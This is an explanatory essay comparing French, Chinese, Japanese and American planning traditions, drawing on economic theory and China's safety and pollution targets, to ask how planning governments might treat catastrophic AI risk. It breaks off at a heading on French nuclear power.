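# State planning traditions and how national AI strategies handle safety and long-term risk

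## What is state planning, and who still does it?

State planning is the practice of setting economic and social goals several years ahead and using public money, regulation and officials to pursue them. The Soviet Union ran its economy this way from Stalin's time, France began a looser version in 1946, and China adopted the Soviet method in 1953. Other governments, including the American and British, have followed a market-led approach, in which private firms decide most investment and technical direction and the state steps in to correct particular failures. A country has a planning tradition if it has a history of steering its economy through official multi-year plans made by a standing public body, even if it no longer makes them.

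Many governments now also publish a national AI strategy, an official document setting out their goals and measures for artificial intelligence. Some of the dangers that worry AI researchers are large, uncertain and hard to price, and a state used to setting goals five years ahead might treat them differently from a state that waits for markets to fail. Testing this requires a narrower definition of "planning", because the word covers practices that have little in common beyond a document with dates on it.

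### Orders, forecasts, targets and rules

Under directive planning, the state dictates what firms produce. China's first five-year plan, of 1953, is an example. *Plenums and Plans in China* (Harris, 2026) describes the plan as a set of detailed quantities that favoured heavy industry and drew part of its funding from farm surpluses. Soviet influence was so strong that one historian of the Chinese economy says the plan was drafted half in Moscow and half in Beijing.

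Indicative planning sets shared forecasts and goals and relies on consultation and incentives instead of orders. In 1947, for example, the first French modernisation fund helped pay for a wide-strip rolling mill for the steelmaker Usinor at Florange, in Lorraine. Planners had made steel a priority because so many other industries needed it. *La planification* (Agacinski, Bueb and colleagues, 2020), a paper from the French government's strategy office, uses the mill to show how the early planners ranked investments by their effect on the rest of the economy. The incentives were substantial, with close to half of all industrial investment in France passing through the state's accounts after the post-war nationalisations.

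Present-day China plans differently. Its five-year plan is an official programme that sets priorities for all ministries and localities and includes a short list of numerical targets. Some targets are binding, meaning that officials must meet them, and others are anticipatory, meaning that the government expects markets to reach them. The plan for 2006 to 2010 set a binding target of a 20 per cent cut in energy use per unit of GDP. In *The Return of Planning in China*, the economist Naughton (2013) explains that the authorities divided this target among local officials, warned them of sanctions if they missed it, and let them choose how to meet it. The official result was a 19 per cent cut, but Naughton adds that statisticians had raised the 2005 baseline by 5 per cent after the plan began, which made the target much easier to reach.

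Market-led governments also have rules and ministries. Through antitrust law, a standard example, the United States government regulates how large and dominant a firm may become, but it has not usually tried to decide which industries the country should have. Setting numerical targets does not make a government a planner either. Naughton notes that Californians do not think of their economy as planned, even though a state board sets greenhouse gas targets for 18 urban areas and the state requires electric utilities to buy a fifth of their power from renewable sources.

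### Johnson's distinction

The antitrust example comes from *MITI and the Japanese Miracle* (1982), a history of Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry by the political scientist Chalmers Johnson. Johnson argued that states are better distinguished by how and why they intervene in their economies than by how much, since all of them intervene. A market-rational state concerns itself with the rules and procedures of competition, while a plan-rational state sets substantive goals, such as which industries should grow, and judges itself by whether it reaches them. Johnson traced the difference to when countries industrialised. In the first to do so, the state had little part in the new industries and took on regulation later, whereas in the latecomers the state led industrialisation.

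Johnson classed Japan as plan-rational and the United States as market-rational. Japanese officials did not normally give firms direct orders. Firms that followed the government's signals got easier access to capital, tax breaks and permission to import foreign technology, though a few, including Sony and Honda, did well without such ties. Johnson called the Soviet economy "plan ideological" rather than plan-rational, because state ownership and planning had become values in themselves there, which no evidence of failure could challenge. A market-rational country can still contain a plan-rational department. Johnson thought the nearest American counterpart to the Japanese ministry was the Department of Defense, which shares its strategic, goal-driven outlook.

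Some of the trade-offs Johnson drew from the comparison bear directly on risk. Plan-rational states are slow to notice harms outside their goals. Japan, for example, kept up rapid industrial growth long after serious environmental damage had become common knowledge. Once such a state changes its goal, it tends to act more effectively than a market-rational one. Johnson's example was how the two countries handled pollution in the 1970s. He also thought that plan-rational states excel at routine problems, while market-rational states do better when a problem is unfamiliar or of unknown size, because their emphasis on rules and executive responsibility helps someone to act. These claims are more hypotheses than findings, since they rest largely on two countries in a single period, and Johnson himself saw each beginning to borrow from the other during the 1970s.

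### France: from the Plan to an advisory office

General de Gaulle created the Commissariat général du Plan in 1946, with Jean Monnet as its head. Monnet had worked on Allied supply boards in both world wars, and the first plan had the same central task of sharing out scarce materials and preventing shortages. Agacinski and colleagues stress that the Commissariat was very different from Gosplan, the Soviet planning agency. It ran "modernisation commissions", one for each major resource or industry, in which employers, trade unionists, civil servants and outside experts worked out common goals. Monnet boasted that more than a thousand people had taken part. In 1961 de Gaulle famously called the resulting targets an "ardente obligation". No law compelled firms to meet them, but the whole nation was supposed to feel bound by them.

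France met nearly all the sectoral goals of Monnet's plan and exceeded those of the second plan, according to a 1994 report to the prime minister that Agacinski and colleagues cite. From the early 1960s the planners widened their scope from industrial equipment to incomes, public services and living conditions. The report also found that forecasts grew less reliable from one plan to the next, as results came to depend more on the world economy.

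In the last quarter of the twentieth century, the French state gave up most of the tools that had given its plans force. It joined a more integrated Europe, dropped exchange controls, sold large public firms and closed the Treasury circuit through which it had financed public investment. The last plan ended in 1993, according to *France*, a country profile from Hamad Bin Khalifa University in Qatar. In 2006 the government replaced the planning commission with a Centre d'analyse stratégique, which it replaced in 2013 with the body that became known as France Stratégie. The 2012 report that prepared the second change proposed an office for foresight, evaluation and public debate, and did not consider a return to planning. France Stratégie's large reports on the coming decade did not lead directly to any public decision.

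The vocabulary of planning returned under President Macron, who created a Haut-commissariat au Plan in 2020, after the first wave of the pandemic exposed shortages of medical supplies. For five years France had two such offices. A decree of 23 May 2025 established a single successor, the Haut-commissariat à la Stratégie et au Plan (2025), or HCSP, which lists its tasks as foresight, strategic studies, evaluation, consultation and the coordination of planning work across ministries. It does not list control over investment or firms. Its output is consistent with those tasks. From October 2025 to June 2026 it brought together business figures, officials and artists for the Haut-commissariat's *France 2035, France 2050. Comment vivrons-nous en France demain ?* (2026), a national foresight exercise that it presents as part of a tradition going back to Monnet. Boursorama's *Dépenses sociales :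 le Haut-Commissariat au Plan appelle à de nouvelles réformes* (2026) reported that the high commissioner, Clément Beaune, published a note in late November 2026 recommending automatic adjustment mechanisms for pensions. The HCSP also published proposals on AI that year.

The money is in a separate investment programme, France 2030, which the government launched in 2021 with €54 billion to spend over five years in ten priority sectors. Writing before France 2030 existed, Agacinski and colleagues judged that an earlier programme of the same type was the closest thing France still had to the old Plan. But they noted that it worked at the edge of the ministries and had none of the Plan's collective bargaining over goals. They also observed that France has had more "plans" since the Plan ended than ever before.

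### China: from quotas to indicators

China's state planning has been less continuous than its name suggests. National planning stopped for a time after the Great Leap Forward of the late 1950s ended in famine, and officials planned only intermittently during the Cultural Revolution. Regular plans returned with the market reforms that began in 1979. The state then stopped using plans to allocate goods, partly at first and, by Naughton's dating, decisively in 1993.

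Heilmann and Melton (2013), in *The Reinvention of Development Planning in China, 1993–2012*, argue that Chinese leaders rebuilt planning alongside the market and kept it central to almost every field of policy, whereas many foreign scholars had concluded that what remained of it was a relic. In their account, planners began to review each plan halfway through and to fold local experiments into national programmes. A Chinese version of the argument, *规划* ("Planning"), lists the state functions that survived the break with the Soviet model: setting long-term priorities, concentrating scarce resources on them, and damping swings in the economy. The new system also tied the evaluation of officials to plan targets, which gave Beijing a hold over provinces that market reform had made more independent.

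China also renamed its planning commission and its plans. In 2003 the commission, originally modelled on Gosplan, absorbed a think tank for market reform and became the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the ministry that drafts the five-year plans. In 2006 the government replaced the word for "plan" in the plans' title, *jihua*, with *guihua*, which suggests strategic guidance more than instruction.

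*The Distinctive Transition of China's Five-Year Plans* (Hu, 2013) measures the shift in China's planning by sorting each plan's quantified indicators into economic and non-economic ones. In the sixth plan, drawn up in 1981, 60.7 per cent were economic, and all of those were mandatory. The economic share fell to 47 per cent in the ninth plan, when most economic indicators had become forecasts, and to 12.5 per cent in the twelfth, launched in 2011. Indicators for education, the environment and living standards took their place. Hu helped to design and evaluate several of these plans and writes as an advocate of the system. The trend is clear despite this, and even though his count gives every indicator the same weight, so that life expectancy matters as much as GDP growth.

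Naughton accepted much of this but disputed the conclusion. He saw the end of planning as a way to allocate resources as the great event of the 1980s and 1990s, and he doubted that what replaced it was as friendly to markets as its defenders supposed. He argued that when a local official must hit an energy target by any available means, the command economy has partly returned. The plan for 2006 to 2010 aimed at a new pattern of growth, but China nearly met the energy target without achieving that pattern. This is a useful warning for any field where the leadership's goal is harder to measure than the indicator it tracks.

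The fifteenth plan, for 2026 to 2030, took nearly two years to prepare, according to Harris. The Communist Party's Central Committee set economic priorities in July 2024. Consultations ran from January to October 2025 and included 35 research projects and more than a million public comments, which officials reportedly condensed into about 1,500 suggestions. The Central Committee then issued recommendations that make up most of the final text, and the legislature approved the plan on 12 March 2026. It has 20 main quantified targets, of which eight are binding and 12 anticipatory. The binding targets include a 17 per cent cut in carbon emissions per unit of GDP. The anticipatory ones include a life expectancy of 80 and GDP growth, for which the plan gives no figure beyond a "reasonable range". AI appears in the plan chiefly as a technology to spread through industry.

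On the same day, the legislature passed a National Development Planning Law. According to *China adopts law on national development planning* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, the law codifies the existing procedure, in which the Party makes recommendations, the State Council drafts the plan and the legislature approves it. *Two Sessions* (2026), a consultancy's analysis, found the law's rules on accountability for unauthorised changes too vague to be effective. By November, ministries had turned the general plan into detailed plans for manufacturing, energy, health care and other fields. In Xinhua's *Economic Watch* (2026), a researcher at an NDRC institute said these sector plans serve as a basis for allocating public resources and directing private investment.

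### Why China and France test different things

Agacinski and colleagues name five features that French plans once combined: a horizon of about six years, a view across all public policy, wide consultation, large public resources tied to agreed priorities, and close coordination of public and private bodies as the work was carried out. China's system has all five, though the Party tightly controls the consultation. The HCSP has the horizon, the breadth and the consultation, but it lacks the money and plays little part in implementation.

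The Chinese case can provide evidence of how a working planning system responds to a new danger, and the French case of whether the habits of mind, administrative routines and public expectations that planning created outlast the plans. If French AI policy turned out to look much like British policy, that would probably mean that a past tradition of planning has little effect, but it would not be evidence about planning still in use. The Chinese case has a different weakness, because the Party directs the courts, the press and the legislature as well as the plan. A distinctive Chinese policy might therefore owe more to that wider control than to any five-year plan.

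### The risks and the claims

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI causes harm on the scale of mass deaths or a lasting loss of human control. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. It need not be catastrophic, since an operator might lose control of one system for an afternoon with little damage. A long-term risk is one whose main harm would fall after the current plan or electoral term, however likely or severe it is. A pension system that will run short of money in 2050 is a long-term risk but not a catastrophic one, while an AI-assisted pandemic in 2028 would be a catastrophe within the period of China's current plan. A government can be good at handling one kind of risk and poor at handling the other, so a record of far-sighted pension reform is weak evidence of how it would handle a dangerous AI model.

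Three claims about planning governments need testing against the record. The first is that they recognise catastrophic AI risk earlier than market-led governments and assign staff and money to it sooner. A passing phrase in a plan would be weak evidence of this, since plans mention many things. The second is that they place more of their compute (the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI models) under state ownership or direction. The test is who decides what the machines are used for, because a government that subsidises a private data centre may leave that choice with its owner.

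The last claim is that planners more often put development ahead of safety when the two conflict. The obvious precedent is Japan, which tolerated pollution for a long time and, in Johnson's account, cleaned it up quickly once the national goal had changed. This claim is compatible with the one about anticipation, because a ministry may describe a danger accurately years before anyone else and still rank it below growth.

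## Why might planning change how a government treats catastrophic risk?

The theory behind claims about anticipation, compute and the ranking of safety is older than AI policy. From the 1940s to the 1970s, economists argued over whether a central body can cope with an uncertain future better than a market. Most of their arguments also apply to catastrophic risk, though at least one then supports the opposite conclusion.

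### The case for looking ahead

Pierre Massé, an engineer who became head of the French planning commission in 1959, wrote one of the fullest defences of planning under uncertainty, *Le Plan ou l'Anti-hasard* (1965). He described civilisation as a long effort to reduce the role of luck in people's lives. Courts, insurance and social security had all done so, and he wanted the plan to do the same for the economy, an aim he called "anti-hasard", or anti-chance.

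Massé's economic argument starts with a manufacturer who is considering building a factory and needs to know what customers will want in several years' time. Customers don't express those future preferences on any market today. Current prices help firms coordinate their present decisions, but are much less useful for judging whether their investments will still fit together later. The economist Gérard Debreu had shown that, in theory, a complete set of markets could solve this problem. A raincoat if it rains and a raincoat if it is fine would be two different goods, each with a price fixed today. Massé admired the idea but thought ordinary people would have to do an impossible amount of forecasting.

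Market prices are even less useful for judging catastrophic risks. Nobody would sensibly buy a contract that pays out if an AI system kills most of the population, and no seller would be solvent enough to pay, so developers can't learn of the danger from the contract's price. Massé did not discuss this case, but his reasoning applies more strongly to it than to factories.

His remedy was to pay people to imagine several futures, including unwelcome ones, and to work back from them to present decisions. *Uncertainty and Planning* (Caldari, 2024), a history of his efforts, describes a study group he set up to portray the France of 1985. The group met in 1963 and 1964, and its report helped shape the fifth plan. The twenty-year view came from the standing body that commissioned the work. A five-year plan alone covers a longer period than the annual budget, but no longer than a five-year term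 of government. France's present multi-year spending laws are weaker because, as Agacinski and colleagues point out, any annual budget can depart from them.

Massé also recognised that technology itself might be dangerous, writing that science now carried the threat of the worst along with the promise of the best. He worried that the logic of computers might come to determine which problems people chose and how they posed them. He feared that human thinking could narrow, which is quite different from fearing a loss of control over computers.

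The British economist James Meade made a different case for planning, based on shared information. Reisman (2018), in *Economic Planning*, traces it to Meade's 1930s proposal for a National Investment Board, to which large firms would report their plans. Meade developed the idea in his 1970 Manchester lectures, *The Theory of Indicative Planning*. Firms' plans can all succeed only if they are consistent, and firms that guess separately cannot check that they are. Meade imagined everyone pooling what they knew in the Albert Hall, a large London concert hall. Nobody would have to follow the resulting plan, whose only purpose would be to improve each firm's expectations.

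Pooling information has limits that matter for AI. *The Controlled Economy* (Meade 2012, first published in 1971) has separate chapters on forecasting with and without "environmental uncertainties", which concern things that no participant decides, such as the weather or the next invention. AI developers do not know how much compute their rivals will buy or how long they will test a model before release. A shared forecast could help with both, and a developer that expected its rivals to test for three months would have less reason to rush. But if no participant knows whether a new model could evade its operators, they cannot find out by combining their guesses.

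### From foresight to action

Massé noted that people in the 1880s could have conceived of a war between Russia and Japan, but not of radioactivity, because nobody could have described its effects or its laws. An AI catastrophe is now more like the war, because researchers have described ways it might happen, though they disagree about how likely it is.

In Massé's scheme, however, imagining a danger is not enough. A forecast must also be "pertinent", meaning that a change in it would change what people do now. He retold a fable about an eighteenth-century world conference on communications, where the delegates discuss horse breeding and carriage springs until a stranger tells them to look into boiling water and magnets. The stranger is right, but coachbuilders and breeders cannot use the advice. An industry ministry might likewise see no way to act on a warning about loss of control of AI.

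The planned response must also be practicable. Massé gave the example of spring 1936, when German troops moved into the Rhineland. He believed that a small French military action would probably have driven them out, but the army had none to offer. General Gamelin asked to mobilise several classes of conscripts, and the government, worried about the coming elections, judged this impracticable. A planning office that foresees a dangerous AI model but has prepared no measure that ministers can accept would be in a similar position.

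Massé began his career in this field with hydroelectric reservoirs, where a single operator makes the decisions and can express the uncertainty as probabilities. He said calculation could be very precise only in simple cases like this. Frontier AI has many developers in several countries, and there is no series of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate a probability.

### What a central body cannot know

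Friedrich Hayek, the economist who became the best-known critic of planning, doubted that a central body could gather the knowledge it needed. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) pointed out that much useful knowledge concerns particular circumstances, such as a manager's knowledge of an idle machine or a shipper's knowledge of a half-empty steamer. A central board cannot get such details from statistics, because compiling them means lumping unlike things together. Prices work better because people can respond to them without knowing why they changed. When tin becomes scarce, for example, its price rises and users all over the world economise on it.

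Hayek conceded that well-chosen experts might be best placed to command scientific knowledge, though someone would still have to choose them. Knowledge about AI danger is partly scientific, since a public institute can collect general findings about how models fail. But it also includes knowledge of particular circumstances, such as what an engineer noticed last week in one company's training run. A ministry that relies on quarterly reports will learn of this late, if at all.

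A defender of planning can answer that prices do not carry this knowledge either. The price of tin rises when tin is scarce, but no similar signal appears when a model becomes more dangerous to third parties. Hayek's argument therefore supports having people close to the machines detect danger, and giving them a way to report it, more than it supports leaving safety to the market. Meade did not expect information to restrain anyone. Reisman explains that Meade paired the indicative plan with a "control plan", which would use laws, taxes and subsidies to deal with harmful side effects. In exceptional cases, it might also protect future generations, who cannot express their own preferences.

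The French forecasts gave the critics more evidence. France's third plan, which began in 1957, aimed for growth of 5 per cent a year, and its planners expected the balance of payments to take six years to recover. According to *French Planning*, a study published by the US National Bureau of Economic Research, growth fell to 1 per cent. The balance of payments recovered in nine months, after a devaluation and budget cuts in which the planners had little say. Unexpected inflation followed during the fourth plan.

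Massé answered the charge of bad forecasting by saying that a plan should have some parts in ink, which are commitments, and others in pencil, which planners can change as events require. For the fifth plan he introduced warning indicators. If inflation, for example, crossed a set threshold, the government would promptly take corrective measures. Vera Lutz, an economist who had written her thesis under Hayek, thought this flexibility destroyed the theory it was supposed to save. Massé did concede a great deal to critics of the forecasts, but his approach is more attractive as a way to handle an uncertain danger, because a government could decide in advance which test result would oblige a developer to stop.

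When the French government introduced a stabilisation plan against inflation in September 1963, it had to abandon many of the fourth plan's objectives, and Caldari notes that the social ones suffered most. A safety goal that is open to revision would face the same risk.

### One forecast or many

Three decades after his first article, Hayek criticized indicative planning directly. In 1975, a group of American senators had introduced a Balanced Growth and Economic Planning Act, inspired by a committee whose leading figure was the economist Wassily Leontief. In *The New Confusion About "Planning"* (also published in Reason as *"Planning" Our Way to Serfdom*), Hayek (1976) objected that such plans confuse a prediction with a target. He saw no reason why announcing a figure should lead competing firms to produce it, or why an official's guess should be better than a manager's. He also asked whether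 all the companies in an industry should act on the same guess.

Suppose five developers each judge whether a new type of model is safe, and each has a one-in-five chance of wrongly concluding that it is. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five miss the danger is 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,000. If they all rely on one official forecast that is no better than their own, the chance is one in five. In this example, Hayek's preference for many guesses over a single forecast looks right.

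Now suppose one developer going ahead in error is enough to cause the catastrophe. If the five developers judge separately, the chance that at least one gets it wrong is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. If they use the shared forecast, it is still 20 per cent. A common rule is therefore better at containing a danger, even though independent judges are better at noticing one. This problem seldom arises in ordinary investment, because a firm that guesses wrong mostly loses its own money. Real developers read the same research and hire from one another, so their errors would not be fully independent, and both results would move towards 20 per cent.

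A market-led government can encourage many independent testers and still impose a common rule by law, without a five-year plan. A planning system adds an official view of the future that officials have reason to defend.

Planning may also bring the state too close to the industry if employers help draw up the forecasts, as they did in France's modernisation commissions. Lutz argued that firms could agree on a single consistent forecast only if there were few of them, so planning pushed each industry to behave like a cartel. Maurice Allais, another economist, told a 1964 congress that French planning risked creating a structure of a "monopolistic and corporatist character". Caldari thinks these fears had some basis, since the planners wanted larger firms.

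A government could inspect a handful of large AI developers more easily than hundreds of small ones. But a planning office that has chosen those developers to drive national growth, and depends on them for its forecasts, has reasons to discount warnings about their products. Defenders of planning reply that market-led governments also have ministries that promote industry and face lobbying from companies, while a planning state can at least order restraint once its leaders want it. Whether such an order works depends on the officials who carry it out.

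### An official with two jobs

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published the standard economic model of this problem in 1991. It concerns people whose job includes several tasks, of which their superiors can measure some better than others. In a simple version, an official divides effort between growth, g, and safety, s, and chooses both to maximise

a·g + b·s − (g² + s²)/2 − k·g·s

Here a and b are the rewards for growth and for safety, which might be promotion, money or praise. The squared terms mean that each extra unit of effort on a task is harder than the last. The final term is the added difficulty of doing both, and k, which lies between 0 and 1 in this example, measures how much the tasks compete, with 0 meaning not at all.

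The official keeps adding effort to each task until the reward for a little more equals its cost. That gives two conditions, a = g + k·s and b = s + k·g. Solving them together gives

s = (b − k·a)/(1 − k²) and g = (a − k·b)/(1 − k²)

as long as neither answer is negative. If the formula for safety gives a negative number, the official does no safety work and sets g equal to a. The table shows some results for k = 0.5.

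| Growth reward (a) | Safety reward (b) | Safety effort (s) | Growth effort (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.27 | 1.07 |
| 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 |

Between the top two rows, the safety reward stays the same, but safety effort falls by a third because growth is now rewarded more. To bring safety effort back to 0.40, the government must raise the safety reward to 0.9. In the bottom row, the official would still be rewarded for safety work but does none, because the reward only just makes up for the growth effort that the work would displace. Safety effort is zero whenever b is no greater than k·a.

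If superiors cannot measure safety at all, they cannot reward it. In the model, b is then zero, and officials put no effort into safety as long as growth earns any reward. Catastrophic risk comes close to this case. If careful work cuts the yearly chance of a disaster from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, a careless official has a 95 per cent chance of a clean record over a five-year plan, and a careful one has a 97.5 per cent chance. Superiors who judge by results can hardly tell them apart. They could count inspections or registered models instead, but then they would be rewarding the count itself, which is the problem Naughton identified in China's energy targets.

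An official may still care about safety without being rewarded for it. Suppose this conscience is worth 0.4 in the same units as the rewards. With a growth reward of 1, the official does no safety work, but if superiors cut that reward to 0.6, safety effort rises to 0.13. Holmström and Milgrom concluded more generally that when an important task is hard to measure, it may be better to weaken the rewards for competing tasks. They also suggest splitting the job. An official who handles only safety, with a measurable reward of 0.8, would put in 0.8 units of effort, twice the figure in the top row. Whoever must choose between the growth office and the safety office would then face the conflict instead.

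How a stronger growth reward affects safety work depends largely on k. Testing that makes a product more reliable may help it sell, in which case k is negative and a stronger growth reward increases safety work. But k is probably high for holding back a profitable model for six months. The same incentives might therefore lead a government to do well on everyday reliability and badly on catastrophic risk.

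A company manager whose pay follows the share price has much the same problem, so the model isn't specific to planning. A plan matters because it can change the rewards of thousands of officials at once, in either direction. Its priorities can also lapse. Agacinski and colleagues observe that growth was a goal in the old French plan laws but is only an assumption behind the budget in today's public-finance laws. French officials therefore no longer get a growth target from these laws.

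### What each argument predicts

The arguments lead to different predictions about what planning governments will do, and each would be less convincing if certain things turned out to be true.

| Argument | Anticipation | Compute | Ranking of safety | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight (Massé) | Planners fund work on the danger earlier | The state coordinates data centres and power supply years ahead | Safety becomes an explicit goal with its own measures | Market-led governments create staffed safety bodies first |
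| Pooled forecasts (Meade) | Planners spot races and shortages sooner, but not unknown model behaviour | Firms share forecasts and keep control of their machines | No clear prediction | Firms withhold their plans or ignore the forecast |
| Dispersed knowledge (Hayek) | Developers and outside researchers notice first | Central allocation leaves machines idle or badly used | Rules lag behind the technology | A planning office finds a danger before the laboratories do, or runs its compute well |
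| Official view and ties to industry (Hayek, Lutz, Allais) | Recognition comes late, then suddenly | Favoured firms get the machines | Development comes first until leaders change the goal | Planners restrain a favoured firm before leaders change the goal |
| Competing tasks (Holmström and Milgrom) | Leaders may see the danger while local officials neglect to report it | Officials meet targets for capacity, whatever its use | Safety effort falls as growth rewards rise | Growth targets tighten and safety work holds steady |

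Massé and Hayek disagree about anticipation clearly enough that the dates when each government first assigned staff and money to catastrophic AI risk could help decide between them. But if Hayek was right, governments near the leading developers should learn of the danger sooner whether or not they plan, so an early start in Washington or London might reflect where the companies are.

Evidence that planning states own or direct more compute would be less useful for choosing between the arguments, because several of them are compatible with it. They differ mainly over how the machines are then used. High use by many different researchers would count against Hayek's argument. Warehouses of idle chips would be consistent with both his argument and the model of competing tasks.

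When a government gives safety low priority, the timing of any change can show why. If the obstacle is the official view, officials should change their behaviour once the leadership clearly decides to prioritise safety. If the obstacle is how officials are rewarded, they will repeat the new priority in speeches but carry on as before until someone changes what earns them promotion.

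## How have planning governments handled earlier dangers?

China and France have run large programmes involving dangers that officials already understood, so their records are a first test of these predictions. China set limits on accidental deaths and sulphur dioxide emissions and tied officials' careers to meeting them. France started building dozens of nuclear reactors in little more than a decade, while a single ministry both promoted and inspected the industry.

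### Ceilings on accidental deaths

In the early 2000s, accidents in coal mines, chemical plants and other workplaces were killing so many Chinese workers that the country's rate of worker deaths was more than 20 times Britain's, according to *Staying beneath the death ceiling* (2017), an American Economic Association interview with the economist Raymond Fisman. In 2004 the central government introduced "death ceilings", which limited the number of accidental deaths in each province for each of several categories. Exceeding a ceiling harmed provincial officials' chances of promotion.

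In *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, Fisman and Yongxiang Wang (2017) found a sharp break at the ceiling in every category, with many reported death totals just below it and far fewer just above. Chance would not produce this. Suppose a province's safety work brings its expected deaths to exactly 100, which is also its ceiling. If the deaths are independent, the total will be between 96 and 100 in about 20 per cent of years, and between 101 and 105 in about 19 per cent. An official close to the ceiling in December could save lives by shutting some mines, or could leave some deaths out of the count. Fisman and Wang thought the pattern pointed to manipulation of the figures.

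The ceilings may still have saved lives. Reported deaths fell further in provinces that tied promotion more firmly to safety. But officials there also had more reason to hide deaths, and the reported totals alone can't show how much of the extra fall was real. Each year's deaths also influenced the next year's ceiling, so a province that did well could expect a tighter limit. Fisman and Wang looked for evidence that officials exaggerated deaths to avoid a tighter limit and found none.

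Another study by Fisman and Wang, *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections*, suggests that the incentives did change how inspectors behaved. It found that workers at politically connected Chinese companies died at two to three times the rate of workers at unconnected ones. Connected companies received fewer reports of major safety violations than other companies in years without a fatal accident, but just as many in years with one. Inspectors most likely overlooked hazards at connected companies until somebody died. The link between connections and deaths was weaker in provinces where safety regulators had to meet targets to win promotion. Those provinces may have differed in other ways, but the finding suggests that career incentives can partly offset the close ties between officials and companies that critics of French planning feared.

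### The sulphur dioxide target

Sulphur dioxide, which comes mainly from burning coal, causes acid rain and harms people who breathe it in high concentrations. The Chinese government set a goal of cutting national emissions by 10 per cent in each of two successive five-year plans. Emissions rose by 28 per cent under the plan for 2001 to 2005 and fell by 14 per cent under the plan for 2006 to 2010, according to *Sulfur dioxide control in China* (Schreifels, Fu and Wilson, 2012). The economy grew strongly in both periods, so a slump does not explain the fall.

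The earlier goal had little political backing. In 2006 the environmental regulator signed a binding target with each province, ranging from no cut to more than 25 per cent. Stoerk (2018), in *Effectiveness and cost of air pollution control in China*, describes these as "veto" targets, because a provincial leader who missed one lost credit for every other achievement, including growth. Superiors could impose financial penalties on officials who failed repeatedly, block their careers or remove them from office. *Allocation of Environmental Targets in China* notes that these sanctions fall on individuals within the administration and are neither legal nor public.

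Beijing also put more pressure on polluters. *The Case of Sulfur Dioxide Control*, a chapter by the political scientist Shiran Victoria Shen, reports that the number of on-site inspectors rose by nearly a fifth between 2005 and 2008, to 59,477. Many small, inefficient power stations had to close. Firms had found it cheaper to pay the charge on emissions than to prevent them, which cost about 1.2 yuan per kilogram. In 2007 the government doubled the charge to 1.26 yuan per kilogram.

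At first, however, the provinces supplied the figures by which Beijing judged them. They roughly estimated their sulphur emissions by multiplying the coal they used by a standard factor for its sulphur content, which left plenty of room for misreporting. A 2007 legal change put the central environmental regulator, which became a ministry the next year, in charge of reporting. By July 2008, automatic monitors at the main industrial polluters were sending readings directly to local environmental agencies.

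A satellite that NASA launched in 2004 provided an independent check on the whole period, because it carried an instrument that could detect sulphur dioxide from space. The most precise readings became available only in 2014, so Chinese officials are unlikely to have used them during the plan. Stoerk used them to compare provinces with strict and lenient targets. The official figures show larger cuts in provinces with stricter targets over the plan as a whole. The satellite readings show this effect only from 2008, once the central government could monitor pollution for itself. Before that, provinces had complied mostly in words. Political reports contained 30 per cent more statements about air pollution where the target was stricter by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely the targets varied).

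The later cuts were real. Stoerk found that a target one standard deviation stricter reduced sulphur dioxide by 11 per cent in polluted cities, where the satellite signal is easiest to separate from noise. This figure comes from comparing provinces and doesn't measure the national fall.

Shen's account helps to explain the delay. Scrubbers, which remove sulphur from a power station's exhaust, are expensive to run, and firms often switched them on only when inspectors were present or likely to come. The head of an environmental bureau in Sichuan compared inspectors and factories to Tom and Jerry. Automatic monitors make this evasion much harder. Stoerk also found no sign that provinces with more enforcement officials relative to their area made larger cuts, though the data covered fewer than half of China's enforcement officials.

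Later satellite work supports the overall result. *India Is Overtaking China as the World's Largest Emitter* compares each country's sulphur dioxide emissions with the coal it burned. From 2005 to 2007 the ratio of emissions to coal was about the same in both countries, which suggests that neither was controlling the gas much. China's ratio then fell by about four-fifths, while India's hardly moved. India also had five-year plans in these years, so having a plan was clearly not enough. *Satellite NO2 retrievals suggest China has exceeded its NOx reduction goals* (de Foy, Lu and Streets, 2016) found good agreement between official figures and satellite readings for China's next plan, which aimed to cut nitrogen oxides by 10 per cent.

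The target also changed how officials balanced pollution against growth. Chen, Li and Lu (2018), in *Career concerns and multitasking local bureaucrats*, studied city mayors and Party secretaries after late 2005, when sulphur dioxide became a main criterion in their evaluations. Emissions fell significantly, and so did GDP growth. This fits the model of an official with two competing tasks. It also counts against the idea that Chinese officials always put growth first, since they gave up some growth once their superiors rewarded them for cleaner air.

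Officials also tended to do no more than the target required. *Hybrid Contracts, Multitasking, and Incentives* (Cao, Weng and colleagues, 2023) examined daily air quality in Chinese cities whose officials faced a minimum air quality standard and strong rewards for growth. Air quality worsened significantly once a city was certain to meet its annual target. It tended to improve when a city was certain to miss, perhaps because officials hoped to limit the blame, but it improved less where they faced more pressure for growth. Other pollutants got worse while China was meeting its sulphur target. Fine particles and ozone became the main air problems in many regions, and policy changed markedly only after a winter of severe smog in eastern China in 2013.

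### The American comparison

The United States instead used tradable permits to cut emissions of the same gas. In 1990 Congress set a goal of cutting annual sulphur dioxide emissions to 10 million tons below their 1980 level, and capped the total from power stations. Each station needed a permit for every ton it emitted and could buy permits from others or sell its own. Harvard Magazine's *How to Reduce Air Pollution in China* (2008) describes such trading as a way to reduce the cost of cutting pollution. Power-station emissions fell by about a third between 1990 and 2005.

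Both governments therefore set a national target and a deadline. In China, officials divided the cuts among the provinces and risked their careers if the targets were missed. In the United States, companies chose how to comply and paid a fine for every ton they emitted without a permit. American law required continuous monitors in power-station chimneys from the programme's first phase in 1995, while China had comparable equipment in place only halfway through its plan.

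China's method cost more than it needed to. Stoerk calculated that Beijing had demanded large cuts from eastern coastal provinces, where they were expensive, and that trading between provinces would have lowered the average cost from $437 to $323 a ton. In the studies Stoerk reviews, estimates of the savings from trading in the United States range from 16 to 50 per cent. But China made its cut within five years, despite starting with a weak regulator and poor data. Neither country's record suggests that a government needs a planning tradition to control a pollutant it can measure, though China's suggests that planning can speed up the work once leaders are serious about it.

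### French nuclear power

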